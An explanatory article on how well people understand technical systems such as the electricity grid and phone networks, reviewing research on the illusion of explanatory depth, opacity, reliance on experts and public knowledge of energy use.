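# How well people understand the complex technical systems they rely on

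## What counts as understanding a technical system

A technical system is a set of machines, software and organisations that together deliver a service, such as electricity or phone calls. Most people use several every day and could not describe how any of them works. The specialists who build and run them usually know one part well and the rest in outline. Psychologists study what people know about such systems and how accurately they judge their own knowledge, while philosophers ask when it is reasonable to depend on something one cannot check. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made both questions more pressing. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) points out that developers of machine-learning programs, which acquire their behaviour from data, do not choose most of the numerical values that produce that behaviour.

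To charge a phone, a person only has to plug it in. The current comes from a generator that may be hundreds of kilometres away, through a high-voltage line, a substation, a cable under the street, the wiring of the house and the charger, while staff in a control room keep electricity supply and demand in balance. A message that arrives overnight has passed through internet equipment, the phone company's computers, a radio mast and perhaps a cable on the seabed. Each part of these systems has an owner and someone responsible for repairing it.

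### Four things a person may know

Functional understanding is knowing what a system does and how to use it. A phone owner, for example, knows which way the plug goes in and that a full battery lasts about a day. People can have this kind of understanding without any other. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, remark that almost everybody can use the telephone, even to dial overseas, although very few know how the telephone system works.

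Mechanistic understanding is knowing how a system's parts interact to produce what it does. When a phone charges, the charger converts alternating current from the mains into low-voltage direct current, which drives lithium ions from one side of the battery to the other, where they stay until the phone draws power from the battery. An electronics engineer may know every step and still be unable to find the setting that stops an unfamiliar phone from charging past 80 percent.

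Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, use an alarm clock to distinguish the two kinds of understanding. The clock beeps because a circuit between a power source and a buzzer has closed, which is a mechanistic explanation, and it also beeps to wake its owner, which is a functional one. Functional understanding in their sense concerns what a thing is for and doesn't include skill in using it. But someone who can use an alarm clock nearly always knows what it is for, so the term can cover both the knowledge and the skill.

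Predictive understanding is knowing what a system will do in a new situation. For example, an electronics engineer may not know whether phones will still have a signal if the power fails across a whole town, because that depends on whether the local masts have backup batteries and how long those last. A neighbour who has never owned a smartphone but has sat through a few long power cuts might get it right. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld take a similar case from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a person who recognises an unfamiliar object as an alarm clock can predict, without thinking about the physics, that pressing the right buttons will make it sound some hours later.

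Organisational understanding is knowing who runs a system and who is responsible for it. In Britain, the company named on an electricity bill is a supplier, which buys power in bulk and resells it. A separate network company owns the cable in the street, and the regulator, Ofgem, limits what that company may earn. A worker in a consumer advice office could explain all this and send a caller with a dead socket to the right company without knowing what a transformer is.

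In each of these cases, a person relies on a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works that they use to predict or explain what it does. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed existing definitions and settled on a broad one: a mental model lets a person describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it operates and what state it is in, and predict its next state. They concede that this comes close to making "mental model" another word for "knowledge". Kieras and Bovair use the term more narrowly, for knowledge of a device's internal workings.

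The narrower use leads them to propose that knowing how a device works helps a user only if it allows the user to work out what to do with the controls, and that quite shallow knowledge may be enough for that. UC Irvine's course notes *Mental models* make a related distinction between a model of what the system does, which is good for everyday use, and a model of its structure, which is good for breakdowns but hard to acquire from use alone. On either view, a person can go for years without needing the deeper knowledge and then need it when something fails.

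### How the electricity grid works

Power stations, wind turbines and solar farms often generate electricity far from the people who use it. The transmission network carries it most of the way, and distribution networks bring it to homes and businesses. *Explainer of Electricity Transmission Networks*, published by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public corporation that runs Britain's electricity system, compares the transmission network to a motorway system and the distribution networks to local roads. British transmission lines work mainly at 400,000 and 275,000 volts. Transformers in substations lower the voltage in stages to about 230 volts at the socket.

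High voltage reduces the power that a line loses as heat. The power delivered is voltage times current, but the power lost is the square of the current times the wire's resistance. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter.

Grids mostly carry alternating current, which flows back and forth in a regular cycle. It completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Britain and most of the world, and 60 in North America and some other places. The frequency depends on how fast the generators spin. In many large power stations the generator turns once per cycle, which at 50 Hz means 3,000 times a minute, and all the generators of this type on one grid turn in step.

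A power grid's wires store almost no energy, so the power customers draw must come from somewhere at the moment they draw it. If the power stations put in too little, the difference comes from the motion of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the machines speed up and the frequency rises.

How fast this happens follows from the conservation of energy. If the machines hold kinetic energy *E* and supply falls short of demand by an amount *P*, then the frequency *f* drops at a rate of

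*f* × *P* / (2*E*)

per second. (The 2 is there because kinetic energy goes with the square of speed.) Take a 50 Hz grid whose machines hold 200 gigajoules, a figure chosen only for illustration, and suppose that a power station supplying one gigawatt suddenly disconnects. The frequency starts to fall by 0.125 Hz every second. After four seconds at that rate it is 0.5 Hz too low.

That is the limit the rules allow in normal operation. According to NESO's *What is frequency?*, the operator must keep the frequency within 0.5 Hz of the target and aims to keep it within 0.2 Hz. Much of the work is anticipating demand. For example, the control room calls up more generation before people start cooking dinner. The operator also pays for reserves to handle sudden faults, including Dynamic Containment, a service that responds within half a second.

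The heavy spinning machines resist any change of speed. NESO's *Energy explained* (2026) describes this resistance, called inertia, as a shock absorber that gives the control room time to respond. Wind turbines and solar panels connect to the grid through electronics and do not naturally provide inertia, which means a smaller *E* in the formula above and a faster fall. Britain now makes up for some of the loss with batteries, which react almost at once, and with large motor-like machines that spin to provide inertia.

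NESO also says that appliances will not work if the frequency is not 50 Hz. That is too strong for a phone charger, which is typically labelled for both 50 and 60 Hz. The tight limits matter more for generators, because protective equipment disconnects them when the frequency strays too far, and each disconnection reduces supply further.

### How phone networks and the internet work

A mobile phone is a radio that exchanges signals with antennas on a nearby mast or rooftop. Each antenna covers a limited area, called a cell, and the network passes the phone from one cell to the next as its owner moves. The signal usually travels wirelessly only between the phone and the antenna. A cable, most often optical fibre, links the antenna to the phone company's core network, a set of computers that check whether the phone belongs to a paying customer, track roughly where it is so that calls can reach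 it, and connect it to other networks.

Beyond the core network the data travel as packets. The phone's software cuts a photograph into pieces of at most about 1,500 bytes and labels each one with the numerical address of its destination. A three-megabyte picture becomes about two thousand packets. Machines called routers read the address, look up which neighbouring router leads towards it, and send the packet there. No router needs a record of the whole route. If a link fails, the routers around it update their tables and later packets go another way. Software at the two ends puts the pieces back in order and replaces any that are missing.

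Packets travel between continents mostly through undersea cables. *How Does Cyberspace Work?*, a teaching page from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports more than 400 submarine fibre-optic cables with a total length of nearly 750,000 miles. It gives their share as nearly 99 percent of "all our data", which can hardly be right as worded, because a message between two phones in the same city doesn't have to reach the coast. The figure makes sense for traffic between continents. Satellites carry some of the rest. They are slower and more expensive than cables but reach places that have no cable.

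Private companies own most of this equipment and pay for the repair when a ship's anchor breaks a cable. A non-profit called ICANN coordinates names and addresses, and no single international regulator is in charge. Responsibility is therefore more spread out than it is for the British grid. The two systems also depend on each other. Masts, core networks and routers, for example, all run on electricity.

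### How researchers measure understanding

The easiest method is self-rating, in which a researcher asks people to rate how well they understand how a phone charger works, perhaps on a scale from one to seven. The ratings measure confidence. Two people with the same knowledge may use the scale differently, and some will take "understand how it works" to mean "know how to use it". People may also be sincerely wrong, as in the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one can explain something in more detail than one can.

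Researchers can ask people to explain a system in writing or draw it, instead of asking whether they understand it, and then score the result against a list of parts and the links between them. This is the most direct test of mechanistic understanding, and it reveals gaps quickly. However, it favours people who write or draw easily, and it misses what technicians can do with the equipment but cannot put into words. The results also depend heavily on the scoring, because someone who draws a power station, a pylon and a house in a row has identified the right parts but explained very little.

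A factual quiz is easier to mark, and its results are easier to compare across thousands of people. But someone who guesses on four-option questions will get about a quarter of them right, and a person can know that British mains runs at 50 Hz without knowing what would make it change. Good questions test knowledge of how the parts of a system relate. Kieras and Bovair used such a quiz in their experiment. One group learned the inner layout of a control panel, presented as the weapons console of the starship *Enterprise*, and had to pass a multiple-choice test on how its components fitted together before continuing.

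In a prediction task, the researcher changes something and asks what will happen or what to do about it. Kieras and Bovair built faults into their panel. Energy could reach the weapon through either of two stores, but only one had an indicator light, so participants had to infer whether the other was working. Prediction tasks come closest to what people need to do with their knowledge in a power cut. Their weakness is that a participant can reach the right answer by reasoning from the layout, remembering a similar case, or just trying switches until a light flashes. In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair asked people to think aloud as they worked, which helps distinguish these methods.

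Rouse and Morris caution that tests of performance can reveal only so much about a person's mental model. Performance also depends on what the person noticed and how well they handled the controls, and the three influences are hard to separate. They warn that a researcher can adjust an assumed model until it reproduces people's behaviour quite closely and still not have found the model those people use. None of the four methods reveals organisational understanding unless the researcher asks about it.

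### Opacity and reliance

A system is opaque to a person who cannot examine or follow its relevant workings. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition Zednik starts from, calls a process opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain what the system did, and they differ by role. In his example of a program that rates loan applicants, the bank teller needs to know what to type in and which output to pass on, while the engineer needs to know the variables in between.

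Taken strictly, the definition makes almost everything opaque to almost everyone, since hardly anybody knows *all* the relevant elements of anything. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) avoids this by treating opacity as a matter of degree, so that a system is opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp what causes its results. A person who knows that the sound gets louder as the volume switch moves understands something true about the cause, even if they have no idea what lies between the switch and the loudspeaker. The graded version is more useful for grids and phone networks, which nobody knows completely.

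People can also fail to follow how a system works for different reasons. *Grounds for trust* (2019) distinguishes having access to the steps of a process from being able to survey them. A householder has no access to the grid's control room, while an engineer who works there may have access to every reading but be unable to take them all in.

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* lists three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and the scale and character of machine-learning programs. Disclosure can remove the first and training can remove the second, but the third may be impossible to remove. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that programs trained on large datasets are in central respects opaque in principle, to their developers as much as to their users.

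Experts also rely on systems they only partly understand. Keil (2010) notes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that most cognitive scientists who work with brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signals become results, but believe they have good reason to trust the colleagues who do know.

Relying on a system means acting on the assumption that it will work, whether or not one has reasons to think so. Reliance is weaker than trust, which on many accounts also involves expecting good will or commitment from someone. A traveller who leaves home with her train ticket stored only on her phone is relying on the battery and on the electricity supply that charged it last night, even if she has thought about neither. Printing the ticket as well would make her rely on them less without improving her understanding of them.

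## Why people think they know how devices work

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, a 2002 paper on their experiments. Participants rated their own understanding several times and attempted an explanation between ratings.

### The original experiments

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, giving them examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding so that everyone would have roughly the same idea of what a 1 or a 7 meant. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, including a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, showing how each step led to the next.

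Participants then answered a diagnostic question that they could get right only if they knew the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, later used the same procedure with a hand-operated air pump and asked how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber. Finally, participants read a short expert explanation. As Silk-Eglit and Kurtz describe the procedure, people rated themselves again after writing their own explanation, after answering the diagnostic question, and after reading the expert's explanation, when they rated both how much they had known beforehand and how much they knew now.

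People rated their understanding of devices lower after trying to explain how the devices worked. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites a drop of *d* = 0.49, calculated later from the data of Rozenblit and Keil's Studies 2 and 3. The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. If the standard deviation is 1.8 points, a plausible value for ratings of this kind, the drop is about 0.9 of a point, so someone who began at 5 would typically end up near 4.

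The drop depended on the kind of knowledge. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, there was no drop for procedures, such as how to bake a cake, and a much smaller one for facts and stories, such as capital cities and film plots. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) also describes adults as much more accurate in judging their knowledge of these than of explanations. If people were simply overconfident, they should have overrated every kind of knowledge to a similar degree.

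One likely reason for the difference is that some kinds of knowledge are easier to check. A woman who thinks she knows the capital of Peru can try to recall it and see whether a name comes to mind. If she has baked a cake, she has been through every step. It is harder to tell when an explanation of a mechanism is complete. She may know that a car's brakes slow the wheels by friction without noticing that she doesn't know how the pressure of her foot reaches the wheels.

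Researchers have since looked for the illusion in children, in people with views on tax policy and in users of medical AI.

### A test with bicycles

A falling rating shows only that people have changed their minds about what they know, not that they were wrong the first time. In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson tested people's knowledge directly. She asked them to add the pedals, chain and missing parts of the frame to an incomplete sketch of a bicycle. She then asked them to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, to check whether their mistakes came from poor drawing.

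Lawson counted only errors that would seriously impair a bicycle. Some people drew a frame that joined the front wheel to the back wheel, which would make steering impossible. Others ran the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned. Pedal errors included attaching the pedals to the middle of a wheel or leaving them unconnected to the chain. The percentages of people who drew each error were as follows.

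| Group | Frame | Pedals | Chain | At least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 12 | 7 | 36 | 44 |
| 94 non-experts with a hint to think about function | 23 | 11 | 50 | 60 |
| 68 expert cyclists | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

People did little better when they chose from pictures of bicycles instead of drawing one. In the first group, 40 percent still made at least one mistake, so drawing skill was not the main problem. Unfamiliarity wasn't either, since nearly all the participants who rarely or never cycled had once learned to ride. The second group made more errors than the first, even though Lawson had told them she wanted them to think about what the chain does and how a bicycle steers. She attributes most of the increase to the larger share of women in that group. Among the non-experts, men made about a third as many errors as women, and experience with bicycles did not fully explain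 the gap.

The expert cyclists' results show that the task was not unreasonably hard. Most of them rode at least once a week and many did their own repairs, so it is difficult to tell whether they learned where the chain goes from riding or from repairs.

Lawson also asked participants to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale before and after the test. The first group's average went from 4.6 to 4.5 and the second's from 4.2 to 4.0, changes small enough to be due to chance. The effect was much weaker than Rozenblit and Keil's. One explanation is that nobody told the participants which answers were wrong, so someone who had confidently drawn a chain around both wheels had no reason to feel ignorant. People who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer errors, but the correlation in the first group was only about 0.43, so the ratings accounted for less than a fifth of the variation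 in errors.

### Mistaking function for mechanism

A person who uses a zip every day has a good functional understanding of it and may mistake this for an understanding of its mechanism. The question "How does this work?" makes the mistake easier because it can refer to either. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker, who asks how it works but wants to know what to press. A correct answer about short-range radio waves wouldn't help them pair the devices.

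If this confusion causes the illusion, people should rate their understanding lower when the question is clearly about the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students, using a zip and the air pump. Some students rated their general understanding, as in the original procedure, while others rated how well they understood the physical workings. Ratings later dropped considerably less with the second wording (*d* = 0.60), and for the pump they did not drop at all.

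The result is less firm than it looks because it rests on two objects, and the combined analysis uses 131 observations from 83 people, apparently treating two ratings from the same student as if they came from different students. A second part of the experiment also went against the researchers' expectations. They had some students compare the zip with related things, such as buttons, hoping this would bring out deeper knowledge, but it made the drop larger.

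Zemla and Corral used far more objects and asked for only one rating of each. In their first experiment, 329 students rated their understanding of 41 devices, including a stapler, a desk fan and a car. Half saw pictures of the whole devices, and half saw pictures with the parts exposed. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for the whole devices and 4.22 with the parts exposed. Exposing the parts lowered the ratings for every device except a spray bottle, for which the ratings were almost the same.

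That is a large gap, but the pictures may have given people new information as well as reminding them of the mechanism. Someone who has never seen the inside of a desk fan learns from the picture that it has parts he can't name, so it makes sense for him to lower his rating.

Zemla and Corral's second experiment avoided this problem by leaving out the pictures. Before each rating, some of the 381 students judged a true-or-false statement about a mechanism unrelated to the device, such as why scars heal. Others judged a statement about what something is for, and a third group judged none. Average ratings were 4.84 after statements about mechanisms, 5.10 after statements about purposes and 5.11 with no statements.

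The match between the last two figures suggests that people think about function by default, though Zemla and Corral warn against reading much into the lack of a difference. The statements about mechanisms were also harder, which may have lowered ratings by making people feel less competent. The effect was only about a quarter of a point, less than a quarter of the gap that the pictures produced.

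Confusing what a device is for with how it works is therefore a real but probably minor cause of this overconfidence. Rozenblit and Keil reached the same view by testing how well people understood natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no purpose to confuse with their causes. People still overrated their understanding, though perhaps by a little less than for devices.

### Familiar objects and visible parts

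People can also mistake familiarity for knowledge. Zemla and Corral describe an older experiment in which fewer than half of the participants picked out the one accurate drawing of an American penny from a set of fifteen. Familiar things are easy to recognise, and people may take that ease as a sign that they know the details. In another experiment they describe, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one themselves, although a professional pilot judged the video completely useless for learning how.

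Rozenblit and Keil suspected that visible parts add to the effect. Their participants initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a larger share of their parts in view. However, these devices also tend to have fewer parts, so people may really understand them better. Zemla and Corral used pictures that kept the device the same and changed only what people could see, and they found that exposing the parts lowered the ratings.

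The two results can both be right. A bicycle's owner sees its chain every day and can work out what it does by looking, whereas a dismantled stapler is unfamiliar even to someone who owns one. In a web article also called *The Science of Cycology*, Lawson describes giving the drawing test to 58 non-cyclists who had a real bicycle in front of them. Only 2 percent made a frame error, 3 percent a pedal error and 12 percent a chain error. Some realised that they had copied what they saw, but others credited their memory, and one said afterwards that they knew more about bicycles than they had thought.

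People who overestimate how well they understand a bicycle come to little harm, because they can look at it when the chain comes off. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, argues that people have only rough expectations about how things work and fill in the details when they need to, partly by drawing on what other people know. This saves a great deal of learning. It works less well for a phone, because an owner who opens the case sees a battery and some chips and can't tell from their shapes what they do.

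### What people feel they ought to know

People may rate their own knowledge by what they think they should know. In earlier studies, Gaviria and Corredor found that people overrated their understanding more for social and historical topics that they thought it more desirable to be able to explain. For example, people overrated their understanding of inflation more than their understanding of the stock market.

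In 2024 they tried to repeat the result with 255 college students and events from national history. They also had some students memorise dot patterns and syllables while rating themselves under time pressure, to test whether careful thought weakens the influence of desirability. Neither the desirability of a topic nor the memory tasks had a direct effect on the illusion. An unplanned analysis linked poor performance on the memory tasks to a larger illusion, but this link needs a separate test. The evidence on desirability is still mixed, and much of it comes from one pair of researchers.

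The same idea might explain a finding about people with training. According to Gaviria and Corredor, Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil found that graduates overrate their ability to explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics for someone who studied physics. The graduates did not overrate themselves on everyday topics such as how Wi-Fi works. A physics graduate may feel she ought to be able to explain entropy, which no one expects of a historian. She may also remember understanding it for an exam and not notice how much she has since forgotten.

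Lawson's expert cyclists, by contrast, did well on the test, and their average rating rose slightly, from 5.4 to 5.6. Perhaps this is because cyclists regularly see and handle bicycles and soon find out if they put the chain back wrongly, while graduates can go for years without having to explain thermodynamics. This is speculation, since the two studies tested different kinds of knowledge in different ways.

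Rozenblit and Keil found that ordinary people overrate their understanding of everyday devices, so it is harder to explain why the graduates apparently judged their understanding of Wi-Fi accurately. People who know one subject well may be more cautious about others, or Wi-Fi may seem more mysterious than a zip. Either way, how much people overrate their understanding depends on the person as well as the object.

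### Borrowing other people's understanding

In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested whether people feel they understand something better merely because somebody else does. Their participants read short news reports about invented discoveries, such as triangular lightning, glowing rocks and stalactites that hum. Some reports said scientists understood the phenomenon and could explain it, and others said they did not, but none included the explanation. Participants still rated their own understanding higher when the report said scientists understood the phenomenon. Sloman and Rabb named this the community of knowledge effect.

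*You Understand, So I Understand* (Jones and Haga, 2025) summarises these experiments and adds that the effect did not depend on how difficult the phenomenon was, but disappeared when the report said that the scientists' knowledge was inaccessible. So people seem to respond to experts' knowledge only when they could get access to it. They usually can for household devices, because somebody understands most of them and a search engine or repair shop is usually available. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* similarly suggests that people may think they know what they can easily look up with search engines or AI.

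Jones and Haga then repeated the experiment with 291 people, using the humming stalactites and a new invented phenomenon, a desert stone that melts on contact with water. Each person read one report in which scientists understood the phenomenon and another in which they did not. On a five-point scale, mean understanding was 3.11 when scientists understood and 2.70 when they did not. Jones and Haga reversed the scores from each person's second report before calculating these means, so the means are not simple averages of people's answers.

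The effect was stronger when the report came from a local newspaper (3.18 versus 2.60) than when it came from an academic journal (3.05 versus 2.81), although the researchers had expected the opposite. One explanation they suggest is that readers feel closer to a local paper and so find it easier to share in what its sources know.

A simpler explanation is that people misread the reports. One version said that scientists had "thoroughly explained" a cave formation, and a hurried reader might have thought the report itself gave the explanation. Participants did say that they had received more of an explanation in this version (3.21 against 2.54). Jones and Haga argue that a misreading would have raised this score in both versions. But the phrase appeared only in the version where scientists understood the formation, so a misreading could have produced this difference.

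Their second study is easier to interpret, since each of its 396 participants read only one text and the averages were taken directly from their answers. The text described a court hearing in which an expert had assessed a defendant with a fictional technique called Cognitive Intent Imaging. Participants rated their understanding of the technique at 2.07 out of 5 when the expert understood how it worked and at 1.52 when the expert did not. The difference was small, and most people in the first group still did not think they understood the technique well.

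The participants also gave the testimony more weight when the expert understood the technique, rating it 47 out of 100, compared with 32 when she didn't. That is reasonable, because a jury has good reason to doubt a method that the expert herself can't explain. But both groups of participants had learned equally little about how the technique works, so they had no similar reason to differ in how well they thought they understood it.

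### Does explaining expose specific gaps?

The usual interpretation of Rozenblit and Keil's results is that people who try to explain how a zip works discover what they don't know about zips, and so lower their rating of how well they understand them. This gives them no reason to doubt their understanding of helicopters. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested whether trying to explain one thing still makes people doubt their understanding of unrelated things.

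In their first experiment, 240 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, rated their understanding of six devices. Each person then explained one device, assigned at random, and rated all six again. Ratings fell for the explained device and for the other five. Similarity between the devices made no difference. It was unclear whether ratings fell more for the explained device or for the others, because the results varied by device. For instance, people who had explained a zip did not change their rating of a quartz watch.

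This experiment had no comparison group, so the second rating might have been lower whatever people did in between. The second experiment, with 327 people, therefore included a group who copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. The instructions for everyone also defined "understanding" from the start as being able to explain the chain of causes, because the first experiment might just have taught people a stricter meaning of the word. Ratings also fell among those who only copied text, by about half as much as among those who explained.

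Explaining therefore produced a larger drop than copying did, but the evidence is uneven. The extra drop was clear for devices that people had not explained. For the device they had explained, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Meyers and colleagues calculated this with a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction they had predicted. A test that allowed for either direction would give about 0.09, which many researchers would call inconclusive.

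The third experiment tested whether the effect carried over from one subject to another. Its 264 participants rated their understanding of two devices, two natural phenomena (snow and earthquakes) and two political questions (trade with China and immigration). Ratings fell both for the item people had explained and for the rest. They also fell, but by less, among people who had only copied text. There were 145 people who copied and 119 who explained, which suggests that more people gave up on explaining, the harder task. Those who stayed may have been more reflective than those who left. However, Meyers and colleagues point out that the effects were smaller in this experiment than in the second, where the groups were closer in size.

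Repeated rating can account for part of the drop in ratings. Meyers and colleagues estimate its effect at about *d* = 0.10, a fifth of the 0.49 calculated from Rozenblit and Keil's data. In Meyers and colleagues' second experiment, it made up about half of the total drop, because ratings fell much less after explaining than they did in Rozenblit and Keil's data. Repeated rating may fully account for some published effects. Meyers and colleagues cite as a possible example an experiment in which people lowered their ratings after only reflecting on whether they could explain something, without writing an explanation.

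The reason second ratings are lower is uncertain. People may think harder the second time, or take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. A person who has just struggled to explain a zip might also guess that the researcher expects lower ratings for everything. Meyers and colleagues doubt this last explanation because people who explained a speedometer in the third experiment raised their rating for speedometers and lowered their ratings for everything else.

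Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation. Ratings vary a little by chance, so if a researcher picks out unusually high ones, the next ratings of the same items will be lower on average. Suppose a man's rating for zips is 4 on half of all days and 6 on the other half. If a researcher questions him again only after he has said 6, his rating will fall to 5 on average, even though nothing has changed. There would be no average change if the researcher questioned him again whatever he said first.

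Meyers and colleagues did not select high ratings, because they chose the item to explain at random and asked for second ratings of all six. Regression to the mean would also affect the people who copied text as much as the people who explained. The regression objection would apply to Rozenblit and Keil's result only if they had chosen their four items because people rated them highly, and later descriptions of the procedure don't indicate that they did. The objection is stronger against the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that unskilled people overestimate their skill, because researchers there often sort people by their test scores, and some of the lowest scorers were just unlucky that day.

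The evidence supports a narrower claim than the usual one. Trying to explain something makes people more modest about what they understand, but much of that modesty is general, so a drop in someone's rating for zips is poor evidence of how much they don't know about zips. Knowledge of the particular device may still affect their ratings. The rise in ratings for speedometers suggests that some people could explain one better than they had expected, but only about twenty people explained each item, too few to rely on. Meyers and colleagues also left out the diagnostic question and the expert's account, the two stages of the original procedure most likely to show people exactly what they had missed. Scoring each explanation would test more directly whether explaining exposes specific gaps. If it does, the people who explained the zip worst should lower their rating for zips the most, but lower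 their rating for snow no more than anyone else.

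## What the public knows about the electricity system

Much of the research on what people know about the grid began because governments and network companies wanted to build power lines and many residents objected. Researchers have therefore asked people whether they feel familiar with the grid, or would accept a new pylon, more often than whether they can explain how it works. Studies of electricity in the home test knowledge more directly, because researchers can compare people's guesses about how much electricity a clothes dryer uses with the actual amount.

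### How people picture the network

*Visible technologies, invisible organisations* (Devine-Wright, Devine-Wright and Sherry-Brennan, 2010) reports a survey that asked a nationally representative sample of 1,041 UK adults how electricity reaches the home, who is responsible for supplying it and what they associated with the words "National Grid". People mostly thought of familiar, visible things, such as cables and wires, rather than a network. They rarely mentioned the companies that run the transmission and distribution networks.

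A likely reason is that people see wires every day but rarely deal with the companies that own them. These people lacked organisational understanding, and their answers are also weak evidence of mechanistic understanding, since people can mention wires without knowing how the system works.

In the summer of 2023 the research company BMG surveyed 2,359 people in three parts of Britain where new transmission lines were planned: Lincolnshire, the area around Inverness and Keith, and parts of Suffolk and Kent. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Community Benefits for Electricity Transmission Network Infrastructure* (2024), 75 percent claimed some knowledge of electricity networks, but only 8 percent claimed to know a lot. After holding a workshop with 11 or 12 residents in each area, BMG thought understanding might be less widespread than the survey suggested. Local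 arguments about the planned lines may also have made these people better informed than the rest of the country.

Recognition was much higher in the same survey, with 91 percent of respondents recognising the ordinary lattice pylon and 89 percent a substation, although only 41 percent recognised the newer T-shaped pylon. A person can recognise a substation without knowing that it changes the voltage.

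*Public beliefs about high-voltage power lines* (Aas, Devine-Wright and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 5,107 adults in the UK, Norway and Sweden over the winter of 2011–12. People answered on five-point scales with a mid-point of 3.

| | UK | Norway | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the grid | 2.26 | 2.73 | 2.49 |
| Familiarity with the national grid operator | 2.47 | 2.11 | 1.85 |
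| Trust in the operator | 2.76 | 3.22 | 3.0 |
| Acceptance of a power line near home | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.88 |

British respondents felt less familiar with the grid than Norwegians and Swedes did, but more familiar with its operator. Aas and colleagues point out that disputes over new lines had received national news coverage in Britain and Norway but not in Sweden. The British operator's name may also have helped. It was then called National Grid, and people could recognise the phrase without realising that it referred to a company. Between 20 and 45 percent of respondents in each country answered "don't know" when asked whether they trusted the operator.

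In the winter of 2018–19, 25 percent of Americans surveyed felt not at all familiar with the power-line system, and another 33 percent felt only slightly familiar (Romsdahl, Felege and colleagues, 2021, *Americans Support for Renewable Energy is Disconnected from their Understanding*). Yet 48 percent said they lived close or very close to a high-voltage line.

These ratings are low compared with the ones people give household devices. Zemla and Corral's participants rated their understanding of whole devices nearly three-quarters of the way up the scale, while the average ratings for the grid in the three European countries are between a third and a little over two-fifths of the way up. The comparison is imperfect because the grid ratings measure how familiar people feel with it, not how well they think they understand it. Still, people who overrate how well they understand a stapler apparently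 don't feel they know the grid well, perhaps because they never operate it and so have no skill in using it to mistake for deeper knowledge.

### How much electricity appliances use

In *Public perceptions of energy consumption and savings* (2010), Attari, DeKay and colleagues asked 505 people in a national online survey in the United States to estimate how much energy various activities use or save, with a 100-watt light bulb as a reference point. Across 15 activities, people's estimates were too low by a factor of 2.8 on average. They slightly overestimated the activities that use little energy and greatly underestimated those that use a lot.

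Such errors can lead people to save energy in the wrong places. When Attari and colleagues asked participants for the most effective thing they could do to conserve energy, most suggested using things less, for example by turning off lights or driving less, while experts recommend more efficient equipment. However, a household may have good reasons to turn off lights first, since doing so is free and a new boiler is expensive.

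In *Consumers' perceptions of energy use and energy savings*, Lesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) reviewed 14 studies and found the same pattern of over- and underestimates in several. People seem to judge an appliance's consumption partly by its size and how often they use it, which makes a television seem to use a lot of electricity and a rarely used heater seem to use little. In two of the studies, people who were better with numbers gave more accurate estimates.

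The size of the error depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Lesic and colleagues describe a follow-up to the 2010 survey that gave each person one of three reference points: a 3-watt LED, the same 100-watt bulb, or a 9,000-watt electric furnace. The median estimates for a laptop and a clothes dryer, in watts, were as follows.

| Reference point | Laptop (really about 48) | Dryer (really about 3,400) | Dryer divided by laptop |
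|---|---|---|---|
| 3-watt LED | 25 | 100 | 4 |
| 100-watt bulb | 200 | 500 | 2.5 |
| 9,000-watt furnace | 350 | 1,000 | 2.9 |

People who had read about the furnace gave estimates for the dryer ten times higher than people who had read about the LED. The factor of 2.8 therefore reflects the choice of a light bulb as the reference as well as what people know. But whichever reference they had, people thought a dryer used between two and a half and four times as much as a laptop, when it uses about 70 times as much. The finding that people badly underestimate the differences between appliances is therefore more robust than the factor of 2.8.

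Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern if people's estimates were only weakly related to the true figures. Lesic and colleagues accept this but reply that it does not explain why the relationship is weak. This is a good reply, because people who knew the true figures would give estimates that followed them closely.

Two other doubts about these studies are harder to answer. Some studies ask how much electricity an appliance uses in an hour, but people run some appliances, such as toasters, for only a few minutes at a time. Most of the studies also compare people's estimates with general figures for that type of appliance, not with meter readings from their homes. Researchers may therefore mark a man's estimate for his thirty-year-old freezer as far too high when it is correct for that freezer.

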